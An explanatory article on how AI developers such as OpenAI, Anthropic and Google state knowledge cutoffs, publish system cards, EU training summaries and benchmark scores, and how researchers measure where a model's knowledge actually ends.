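# How AI developers disclose knowledge cutoffs, limitations and benchmark results at model release

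## What developers publish when they release a model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers release new versions every few months. With each new version, the developer publishes release documents: an announcement, a report on testing, reference pages for programmers, help pages and, in some places, legally required summaries. Readers use these documents to find out how recent a model's knowledge is, what the model cannot do and how it scored on tests.

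### How a language model is made

OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it trains its models on public internet pages, material from partner organisations, and material that users, paid trainers and researchers provide or generate. It filters out spam, hate speech and other text it does not want the models to learn from.

Pre-training, the largest stage, comes next. The developer shows the model the text and has it repeatedly predict the next word. OpenAI's example is the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random, but they improve as training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Several endings to OpenAI's sentence are plausible ("right", "around", "back"), which is one reason the same question can get different answers on different days. Nobody can search the weights,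 as they could an archive, to see when a given fact went in.

In an account of its methods at the time of GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) explained that a single round of pre-training can occupy a supercomputer for months. The resulting base model is awkward to use. When asked to write a story about a princess, GPT-4's base model would usually continue the sentence, for example with "about a princess who loves horses", instead of writing the story.

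Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and the developer trains the model on both. This stage can also teach a model to use a search tool or express uncertainty, as O'Reilly describes. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to teach its recent models to work through a problem at length before answering.

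The developer fixes the model's weights at release, and conversations do not change them. The weights contain no information about events after the last training data, so the model can get that information only from text that a user or a tool provides.

Most of the gap between the last training data and the release arises because the bulk of the data has to exist before pre-training begins, and post-training and safety testing come afterward. OpenAI spent six months on post-training alone before it released GPT-4. A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of the model's knowledge, however the developer defines that. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has a stated cutoff about four months before its release.

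A gap of several months between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release seems to be normal. Astra's was four months. A list on a personal website, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), puts the gap at nearly five months for the earlier GPT-5.5 and about six for GPT-5.4. Astra's gap was no longer than these even though OpenAI said in August that it would slow the model's development until it had safeguards to match the model's hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also held back some larger reinforcement learning runs meant for future versions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

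### The documents of one release

Astra's release is a convenient example because OpenAI published nearly every kind of document for it. Most people will have seen only the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which is both a sales document and a technical one. It opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and quotes firms that tried the model early. Further down, it lists 40 rows of test scores, 27 of which include at least one rival model from Anthropic or Google. Astra does not have the highest score in every row. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions, it scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

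The test conditions are in the small print. Each score is the highest the model reached at any reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, and it warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the announcement, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

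The harness is the software around a model during a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, controls what the model can remember between steps, and may allow retries. The same weights can produce very different scores in different harnesses. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 62.7% in another.

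In a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights alone, without search, tools or supplied documents. The models had tools for the Humanity's Last Exam scores above, so those scores measure a model and its tools together and are weaker evidence of what the weights contain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail on how the company tested the model. A system card is a long report on how a developer tested a model and its safeguards before release. A model card is a shorter, structured document on a model's intended use, data, test results and limits. In 2023 OpenAI described its system cards as reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Much of Astra's card concerns safety: attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help, malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and whether it stays within the limits a user sets. The section on data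 and training is a few paragraphs long and gives no cutoff date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reprints the card's opening summary as a separate page.

Developers also revise release documents after publishing them. The system card lists corrections made on three dates in September. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark that tests medical answers, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. The card now gives 64.7 for the version aimed at clinicians, while the announcement gives 63.4.

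OpenAI changed its Astra announcement within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that the reported rate of false statements on an internal test had dropped from 4.2% to 2%. By the next day it was back at 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most such tests have a few percentage points of noise and that it had made fixes to publish its best estimates. That may well be right, but an outsider could hardly check it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card gives very little detail about the test and omits even the number of questions.

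OpenAI gives the cutoff date on a page for programmers who want to build Astra into their own products. The page has the same title as the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but mostly different content. It lists prices, five settings for reasoning effort, the tools the model supports, and how much text it can handle at once. The entry "Apr 30, 2026 knowledge cutoff" appears between the maximum length of an answer and a note on reasoning, with no definition of the term. Amazon, which also sells access to the model, repeats the date on its own customer page, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

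OpenAI also published the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because European Union law requires it. This seven-page form, partly made up of tick boxes, includes facts that the announcement leaves out. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the training material came from the company's earlier models. The form also lists when data was collected, and some of those dates are later than the cutoff on the developer page.

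The form is vague on other points. The box for 10 trillion tokens is the top one, so the true figure could be far higher. OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the websites it crawled only by type, such as academic repositories or government resources. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also describes the data behind the company's systems in general terms.

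Someone who wants to ask Astra about a law passed in June 2026 needs to know the model's knowledge cutoff. The main text and tables of the announcement don't include it, and this person has no obvious reason to look at a page of prices for programmers. Knowing where OpenAI publishes cutoffs also doesn't help much with another company's model. Anthropic lists the dates for its Claude models on a help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, including January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7.

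### Four statements and the people who rely on them

Outsiders mostly learn four things from these documents: how recent the model's knowledge is, whether it learns from use, whether it can look things up, and how it scored on benchmarks.

Users need the stated cutoff to judge whether an answer about a recent event could be right. Software developers need it to decide whether to connect the model to a search engine and to judge whether it is likely to know the current version of a programming tool. Researchers use it to test whether a model can solve a problem rather than recall the answer. This requires questions that were not in the training data, and the simplest way to get them is to use material from after the cutoff. For example, OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have already seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws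 dating from June to August 2026. How well this protects against recall depends on which of the model's dates one counts from.

*LLMLagBench* (2025), a method for finding where a model's training data ends, describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues that counted from the model's release date instead of its cutoff. This is cautious, because the cutoff can't be later than the release. But training data often ends well before release, so this approach excludes usable material from between the two dates.

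Whether a model learns from use matters to people who expect it to remember a correction, or who worry that it will repeat a private letter to a stranger. The weights of the model in use are fixed, so they cannot retain either the correction or the letter. However, OpenAI may train later models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out, though it does not do so with conversations from its business products, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT*. The EU form has separate questions about data from use of the model itself and data from the company's other products. For Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second.

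Software developers mostly want a model's behaviour to stay the same so that their programs keep working. OpenAI therefore offers snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that customers can keep using.

Whether a model can look things up depends on the product built around it. OpenAI lists web search among the tools that Astra supports, so an application built on Astra can offer search, but it may not. A user who wrongly assumes that the model has searched may take an old fact for a current one. The system card reports a test of a related failure, in which OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer did not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra.

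Benchmark scores have the widest audience. Customers use them to choose between models, and Forlini notes that a top ranking can also help a company hire engineers. Test results also affect safety decisions. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous its abilities are, and Astra was the company's first model to reach the level the policy calls Critical for cybersecurity. Governments follow such findings too. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the model.

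These readers tend to want a single number, but a benchmark score depends on more than the model. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects the exact version of the model, the time and computing power it may use, the harness and the grading method. These often keep changing until the last days before a launch, so late revisions did not surprise Chen. He would like companies to report what has changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

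## Which date a knowledge cutoff refers to

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 technical report, released in March 2023, that most of the model's pre-training data ended in September 2021. It added in a footnote that both pre-training and post-training had used a small amount of newer material. A correct answer from GPT-4 about an event in 2022 would therefore be consistent with the stated date.

OpenAI's developer pages now give a date without this explanation. Other companies give dates that mean something slightly different. The difference is usually a few months, but for one Google model it is more than a year.

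### Four dates

The word "cutoff" can refer to any of four dates. The first is the stated cutoff, whatever the developer means by it. The second is the reliable knowledge cutoff, which is Anthropic's term. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's reference page for programmers, defines it as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The third is the training data cutoff, which the same page lists separately. It is the date of the latest material used in training. The fourth is the latest collection date, when the developer last gathered any data for the model. Developers give it in the training data summaries that EU law requires.

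For a given model, the reliable knowledge cutoff usually comes earliest, followed by the training data cutoff and then the latest collection date. A developer that publishes a single date could mean any of the three.

The collection date is the easiest to misread because it records when the developer obtained a text, not when somebody wrote it. A page that a crawler downloads in May 2026 may have been on the web since 2009. The latest collection date is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned in training. It only sets an upper limit on how recent that knowledge can be, because nobody can collect a report of an event before it happens.

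The dates differ partly because developers keep adding data in post-training, often until shortly before release. Most of this data is newly written but doesn't cover recent events. If an accountant writes a worked example for OpenAI in July, it teaches the model some accounting but probably nothing about what happened that month.

The other reason is that people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose a crawl ends in May 2026. It contains a few weeks of news reports about an election held in April 2026, but its coverage of an election held in April 2024 also includes encyclopaedia articles, court rulings, academic papers and many passing mentions in texts on other subjects. A model learns a fact better the more often the fact appears in its training data, so it will learn much more about the 2024 election, even though both took place before the crawl ended. Its knowledge declines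 gradually over the last months of the data instead of stopping on a particular day. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tests financial knowledge month by month, therefore looks for both the date when a model's accuracy begins to fall and the date when it reaches its low level.

When a model's knowledge declines gradually, choosing a reliable knowledge cutoff requires judgement, so two companies with identical data could state different dates in good faith. Anthropic's definition contains no threshold, such as a share of questions the model must answer correctly.

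### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. In the EU summary for the model, OpenAI states that its own crawler, GPTBot, gathered web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and that the training data as a whole includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". The August date is fourteen weeks after the stated cutoff and four weeks before the release.

The end of the crawl fits the stated cutoff well. If GPTBot stopped some time in May, April was the last full month it covered, and 30 April would be a natural choice for a single date, though this is only a guess.

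The August date is harder to interpret. OpenAI lists several kinds of training data without dates: conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, private datasets from other companies, tasks that experienced professionals helped to write, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. Any of these could have supplied the August material, and Astra would have learned very different amounts about the summer of 2026 from each. People discuss the news with ChatGPT, so conversations from July could well mention that month's events. The professionals' tasks probably contain much less about current events.

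Synthetic data could contain even less recent information. OpenAI generated some of Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.6. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026), a website that tracks the dates of 20 models, lists GPT-5.6's cutoff as 16 February 2026. Unless OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 newer documents, anything it wrote in July would contain very little from after February.

The form asks for the latest date of collection, so 6 August is presumably that date. But because OpenAI wrote "some data", its answer would still be literally true if it had collected other data later. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 of these summaries by early August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the group criticised a very similar phrase of Anthropic's as an example of wording that gives only the impression of information.

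AIAL also pointed out that developers could easily be more exact by saying which version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, they used. Each version corresponds to the time of collection, so it would show how recent that part of the web text is. Most developers say that they used Common Crawl but don't name the version. OpenAI gives no version for Astra.

The 6 August date may not hold for later versions of Astra. OpenAI says its account of the types and quantities of data also covers later releases. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a model further should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially.

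For a question to Astra about a law passed in June 2026, the relevant date is 30 April. The law was passed after both the stated cutoff and the web crawl. Astra might have picked up a mention of it from a conversation, but that would be a poor basis for legal advice.

A researcher who wants to be sure that a model could not have seen a test question should count from 6 August rather than from the stated cutoff. The software flaws in OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench all date from June to August 2026, after the stated cutoff. But OpenAI was still collecting some training data in June and July, when many of these flaws were new. The stated cutoff therefore doesn't rule out that descriptions of them got into the training data, though there is no evidence that they did, and most of the late data may have nothing to do with software flaws.

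### Anthropic's two dates

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the model a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* probably explains the difference. It states that the public internet data runs up to February 2025, but gives no dates for the private data from other companies or the material from data-labelling services. The reliable knowledge cutoff therefore coincides with the end of the public internet data, and the material from the next five months presumably came from the other sources.

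The date a reader finds depends on the page. Anthropic's comparison table for programmers lists Haiku 4.5's "Knowledge cutoff" as February 2025. On its help page for ordinary users, Anthropic wrote only that it had trained the model on data up until July 2025. Someone who read only the help page would expect the model to know about events in May 2025, which is after the cutoff in the table. Ordinary users are also the least likely to know that there is an earlier date.

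The help page did not always use the later date, either. In June 2026 it used the same wording to give August 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), August 2025 is the training data cutoff of Opus 4.6, whose reliable date is May 2025. For Sonnet 4.6, August 2025 is the reliable date, and the training data runs to January 2026.

Other websites have copied these dates and changed their meaning. LLM Stats, a model comparison site, gives February 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data, which is five months too early. Jozefiak's list correctly gives July 2025 as Haiku 4.5's "Training cutoff", but it also says that Astra's training data stops at 30 April 2026, and OpenAI's EU summary shows that some of that data is later. The file-storage company Box, which offers Claude models to its customers, has its own definition. Box's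 *AWS Claude Fable 5 model card* defines the knowledge cutoff as the date after which the model gets no "information updates".

This also affects research. Li and colleagues complain that developers' dates "vary in scope and definition", which makes it hard to compare models by cutoff date. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) put 480 questions about the rules and standards of particular occupations to 15 models, including Haiku 4.5. The models had no web access, and Haiku 4.5 got slightly under half of the multiple-choice questions right. One question concerns the workplace limit for waste anaesthetic gas. Suppose a regulator had changed such a limit in April 2025. A researcher using the training data cutoff would expect Haiku 4.5 to know the new figure, while one using the reliable knowledge cutoff would expect it to give the old one, so they would interpret a wrong answer differently.

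Sometimes researchers also give the date to the model itself. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could spot made-up citations. Most of the models too often flagged genuine papers as fake if the papers were newer than their training cutoff. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to judge. The study included Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff could be given as either August 2025 or January 2026. For a paper from October 2025, the choice of date might change the model's answer.

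Anthropic's two dates have since converged. Among the models listed in *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, they were three to six months apart from Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, through Sonnet 4.6, but they are the same for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both. This is a little surprising, because if people keep writing about events for years, a model whose data ends in June should know June less well than January. Anthropic may have strengthened the model's knowledge of the last few months, or it may now use "reliable" more loosely.

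The gap between the reliable date and the release has also shrunk, from more than seven months for Haiku 4.5 to about two months for Fable 5.1.

Even a training data cutoff may not cover all of a model's training data, as in the case of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its models, Anthropic (2026) gives Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, again meaning the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. But Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the EU form for the same model, lists some data from as late as July. The company's crawler gathered web pages from March 2024 to July 2026, so the late data could include web text. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased versions of its models, which could also be very recent.

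Willison (2026), a programmer, published part of the system prompt for Opus 5, the standing instructions that Anthropic puts before a user's messages. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and it restored access on 1 July. The system prompt describes these events and tells the model that they happened after its training data cutoff, so it knows about them only from the prompt. Yet Anthropic was still collecting some data in July. It evidently does not count this data when it sets the cutoff, or does not expect the model to have learned much about current events from it. Either way, Anthropic uses the earlier date to judge what its model knows.

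Anthropic's *Models overview* gives less detail for the newest models. It lists one date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for each model's reliable and training data cutoffs. But in the hub's version of 2 October 2026, the summaries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 gave no cutoff, although the summary for Opus 5 still included one.

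### Models whose knowledge ends at different times

*Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card for its September 2026 model, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026. It also warns that in some domains, which the card does not name, the model's knowledge may go no further than January 2025, like that of the rest of the Gemini 3 family. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for the previous model, has the same warning.

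January 2025 would be the safer choice for a reliable knowledge cutoff under Anthropic's definition, because it is the only date that applies to all subjects. March 2026 is closer to a training data cutoff. A user who sees only March 2026 could misjudge the cutoff by fourteen months, and cannot tell in advance which questions are affected.

The mixture probably comes from the way Google built the model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* lists a January 2025 cutoff for every Gemini model it covers from 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 3.5 Flash in May 2026. This suggests that Google reused all or much of its pre-training data and made its improvements in the later stages. Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash may have the same base, with newer material added on some subjects.

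*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.4, which came out between December 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, the same as GPT-5. The gap between cutoff and release can exceed a year when a developer releases a new version without newer data, so readers can't infer more recent knowledge from a higher version number.

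The table below compares how developers state the date. The entry for Grok 4.6, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, comes from Jozefiak. The entries for two models from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax's M3, come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | September 2021 | End of most pre-training data, with a little later data |
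| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 or July 2025 | Reliable knowledge cutoff and training data cutoff; the help page gives only July |
| Qwen3.7 Max | May 2026 | 2026 | Year only |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | January 2026 | In a template file that comes with the model |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | May 2026 | Reliable knowledge cutoff; some data from as late as July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1 February 2026 | Exact day |
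| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | June 2026 | Same month for reliable knowledge and training data |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | January 2025 in some domains |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Exact day, undefined; web crawl to about May 2026, some data from as late as 6 August |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | June 2026 | Same month for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

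An exact cutoff day isn't necessarily more informative than a month. OpenAI doesn't define its 30 April cutoff, while Anthropic gives at least a rough definition of its "June 2026" cutoff.

### Developers that give no date

In September 2026, Jozefiak could establish a cutoff for only 10 of the 20 models on the list. The other 10 included all the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as two from Meta's Muse series. Meta had given a cutoff of August 2024 for its older Llama 4.

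Jozefiak warns that a blank does not prove that a company never published a date. For example, Jozefiak took the details of Gemini 3.8 Flash from a developer changelog and found no cutoff, but Google gives one in the model card. Some other blanks may have the same explanation.

Chinese developers that give a cutoff date often put it where few users would look. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, Alibaba states the cutoff of its Qwen models only in the system prompts of its service for programmers, and for recent models it gives only the year 2026. One version of Qwen3.5 Plus has the date 15 February 2026 in its name, so its training data could cover at most about six weeks of that year, and may cover less given how long training and testing usually take. Qwen3.7 Max, from May, has the same stated cutoff, but its training data could extend several months later.

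In June 2026, Moonshot's documentation for its Kimi models did not give knowledge cutoffs. The April 2025 cutoff reported for Kimi K2.6 came from reviewers who cited Moonshot's launch material.

The EU summaries could fill some of these gaps, since the form has a field for the latest date of data collection. Mistral has published several. But by early August AIAL had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, which already states a cutoff for its M3 model.

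The reasons a company might omit a cutoff date are mostly guesswork. One possible reason is that an old date makes a new model look outdated. Gemini 3.5 Flash's cutoff was already sixteen months old at release, and Jozefiak's list puts the "stalest" models at the top. A company may also consider the cutoff unimportant if it expects customers to connect the model to a search engine. Or it may have no good date to give, because any single date will mislead someone if the model was trained in many rounds, each with different data.

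Copyright could be another reason developers don't give exact dates and sources, which would help publishers work out whether a company had used their material. AIAL notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments. But Anthropic has given more detail about its cutoffs than most companies, so the risk of a lawsuit can't be the whole explanation.

A missing cutoff date is a particular problem for anyone testing models on new questions. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared methods for improving the code that models write. On an older benchmark, whose answers had probably leaked into the training data, several methods seemed to make the code much less correct. These losses did not appear on programming contests held after every model's cutoff, and therefore new to all of them. For a model with no stated cutoff, a tester has to use the release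 date instead, as Zhu and colleagues did.

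## How outsiders measure where a model's knowledge ends

A tester who has no stated cutoff, or doesn't trust the developer's, can try to measure it by giving the model material from many different months and finding the point at which it starts to do badly. Some papers call this measured cutoff an effective cutoff or a boundary. Most attempts follow one of three methods, which can produce quite different dates for the same model, partly because they measure slightly different things.

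### Comparing old versions of a page

Every old version of a Wikipedia article remains available online. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles. If a model learned mostly from the articles as they stood in March 2020, it should predict that month's wording better than earlier or later wording.

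They measured this with perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. At 1/2 it would be 2. A lower score means better prediction.

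Cheng and colleagues computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the scores and averaged the rest. They rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 because raw perplexities from unrelated models are not comparable. The month with the lowest value is the measured cutoff. News articles don't change much after publication, so for news they used 500 New York Times articles from each month and looked for the month when perplexity began to rise.

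The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a public dataset. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, which its makers deliberately included three times, and the models predicted the March 2020 versions best. RedPajama, a later model, was best at predicting versions from the middle of 2019, even though its training data includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

RedPajama's training data is also public, so Cheng and colleagues could search it for an explanation. More than 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023, which the researchers traced to two causes.

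One was the failed removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text before training, but their software misses many copies, especially ones with small differences. The dataset behind the Falcon models excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its articles from other websites. Two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty differed only in their footnote numbers. Software also missed exact copies, and RedPajama's data contained the same text about the actor Adam Sandler ten times. The newest version of an article usually appeared only once, so the older ones outnumbered it.

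The other cause was old pages in new web crawls. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016. A developer who adds a new crawl to make a model more current therefore adds a lot of old text too.

A comparison of two versions of Pythia, one of the models trained on the Pile, shows how much repeated training data affects the measurement. The standard version has a sharp low point in March 2020. The other version was trained after the developers removed duplicates from the data, including the deliberate extra copies of Wikipedia, and its low point is earlier and much less distinct.

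This means a model can be trained on the current version of a fact and still be more likely to give an old one. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 articles, but the 2019 ones appeared more often.

The method needs the probability the model gives to each token of a supplied text. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with public weights, but usually not from models like Claude or GPT. The method also finds the version of a text that the model knows best, which may be much older than the most recent thing it learned. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's estimates with the known end of the training data for 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. The average was six months for the five models trained on the Pile, but the error for one of the newer models was more than five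 years.

Their own method is a grammar test. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked whether it assigned more probability to "was" and "were" or to "is", "are" and "will". They took the first year for which the second group was more probable as the estimated cutoff, which was off by 0.85 years on average. The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who wanted to know which version of a source dominates, but it shows that the low point of perplexity is a poor guide to when a modern model's data ends. The grammar test is too coarse to check a developer's date to within a few months and, like the perplexity method, it needs the model's probabilities.

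### Questions about the news

*LLMLagBench* uses ordinary questions, so it works on any model that can answer them. Researchers at the University of Lodz collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then chose 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week, rejecting any that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. One of the chosen questions was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024.

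The tested model writes a short answer or "I don't know". A DeepSeek model then compares the answer with the correct one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The grades, arranged by the date of the event, form a long and noisy series. An algorithm called PELT looks for the places where the average changes. It divides the series into segments in the way that gives the lowest total when one adds up how far the grades lie from the average of their own segment, plus a fixed penalty for each break. Without the penalty, the best solution would put a break almost everywhere. The researchers don't have to set the number of breaks in advance, so the method can find several cutoffs in one model.

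Of the 35 models tested, 22 had two or more breaks. xAI's Grok 4 had breaks only six weeks apart, in November 2024 and January 2025, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had breaks nearly two years apart, in February 2023 and December 2024. It averaged 1.25 points on events before the first break, 0.93 on events between the two, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's stated cutoff, January 2025, fits the second break. Google's Gemma 3 27B had breaks in February 2023 and May 2024, and its stated cutoff was August 2024.

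*LLMLagBench* suggests that such models had one large round of training on older data and later received a smaller amount of newer material. This is plausible in general, but eleven of the models, from nine companies, have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies all finished a stage of training in the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the companies may have used a common data source that has less material after that date. Grok 4 and GPT-4o show no such drop, so the questions can't have become much harder for every model. Whatever the reason, the last break is probably better evidence of a model's own cutoff than the first.

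Refusals can also distort the results. Companies train many models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and such a model would score zero on those events even if it had read about them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last break, so that break could reflect what Anthropic trained it to decline as much as what it knew. The researchers recorded how often each model refused, which shows where refusals may have affected the results but not what the model knew.

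### A monthly quiz on financial facts

*FinCutBench*, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, gets around refusals by making the model choose an answer. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question belongs to the month when its answer became public. Half the questions are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the American market. They cover economic data and policy, industries, market-wide movements, and the prices of single assets. A typical question asks on which of four days in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close.

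The model answers every question three times without search or other tools. Someone who knew nothing would get about 25% right. Li and colleagues start with the month of the model's release and the twelve months before it, and ask whether accuracy declined at all during that time. They divide the period into an earlier and a later part at every possible month. For at least one division, the earlier part must score both above 25% and above the later part, by more than luck would easily explain. The limit on luck comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

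p = exp( −2d² / R )

Here d is the size of the difference, and R is a number that shrinks as the number of questions grows. A large difference over many questions gives a small p. They then raise the p values to correct for testing many divisions. If they find no convincing decline, they add six earlier months and try again, with a stricter threshold each time (0.025, then 0.0083, and so on). The thresholds add up to no more than 0.05, which keeps the chance of a false alarm for any one model below 5%.

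Once a model passes, they fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight slope and a low plateau:

accuracy in month t = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

The last fraction is set to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 if it is negative. S is the last month of the high plateau, and B, the measured cutoff, is the first month of the low one. A computer tries every permitted pair of months for S and B, finds the best high and low levels for each pair, and keeps the curve with the smallest total squared error. As a check, they repeat the fit with a low plateau of at least three months instead of two, and accept the result only if neither date moves by more than a month.

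Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out in October 2025, so the first period ran from October 2024 to October 2025. That period was too short, so it was extended back to April 2024. The decline then had a p value of 0.00544, below the threshold of 0.0083. With April 2024 as month 1, the best curve had S = 10 (January 2025) and B = 11 (February 2025). The fraction is therefore 1 through January and 0 from February on, with no months in between. The model's actual accuracy fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February and then fluctuated at a lower level.

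That is a difference of about 20 questions out of 200. Luck can move a single month's score by around three percentage points in either direction, so the exact month is not very certain. Li and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,000 new sets of questions from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and running the whole procedure on each. They found a cutoff in 89.6% of these runs, but it was February 2025 in only 45.7%. The middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. This range includes Anthropic's stated reliable knowledge cutoff for Haiku 4.5, February 2025, but not the training data cutoff, July 2025.

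### Measured and stated dates

The table gives the results for the main models in *FinCutBench*. The last column shows the middle 90% of the dates from the repeated runs.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
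| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | None | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | None | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | None | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
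| Qwen3.5 4B | None | No decline found | None |

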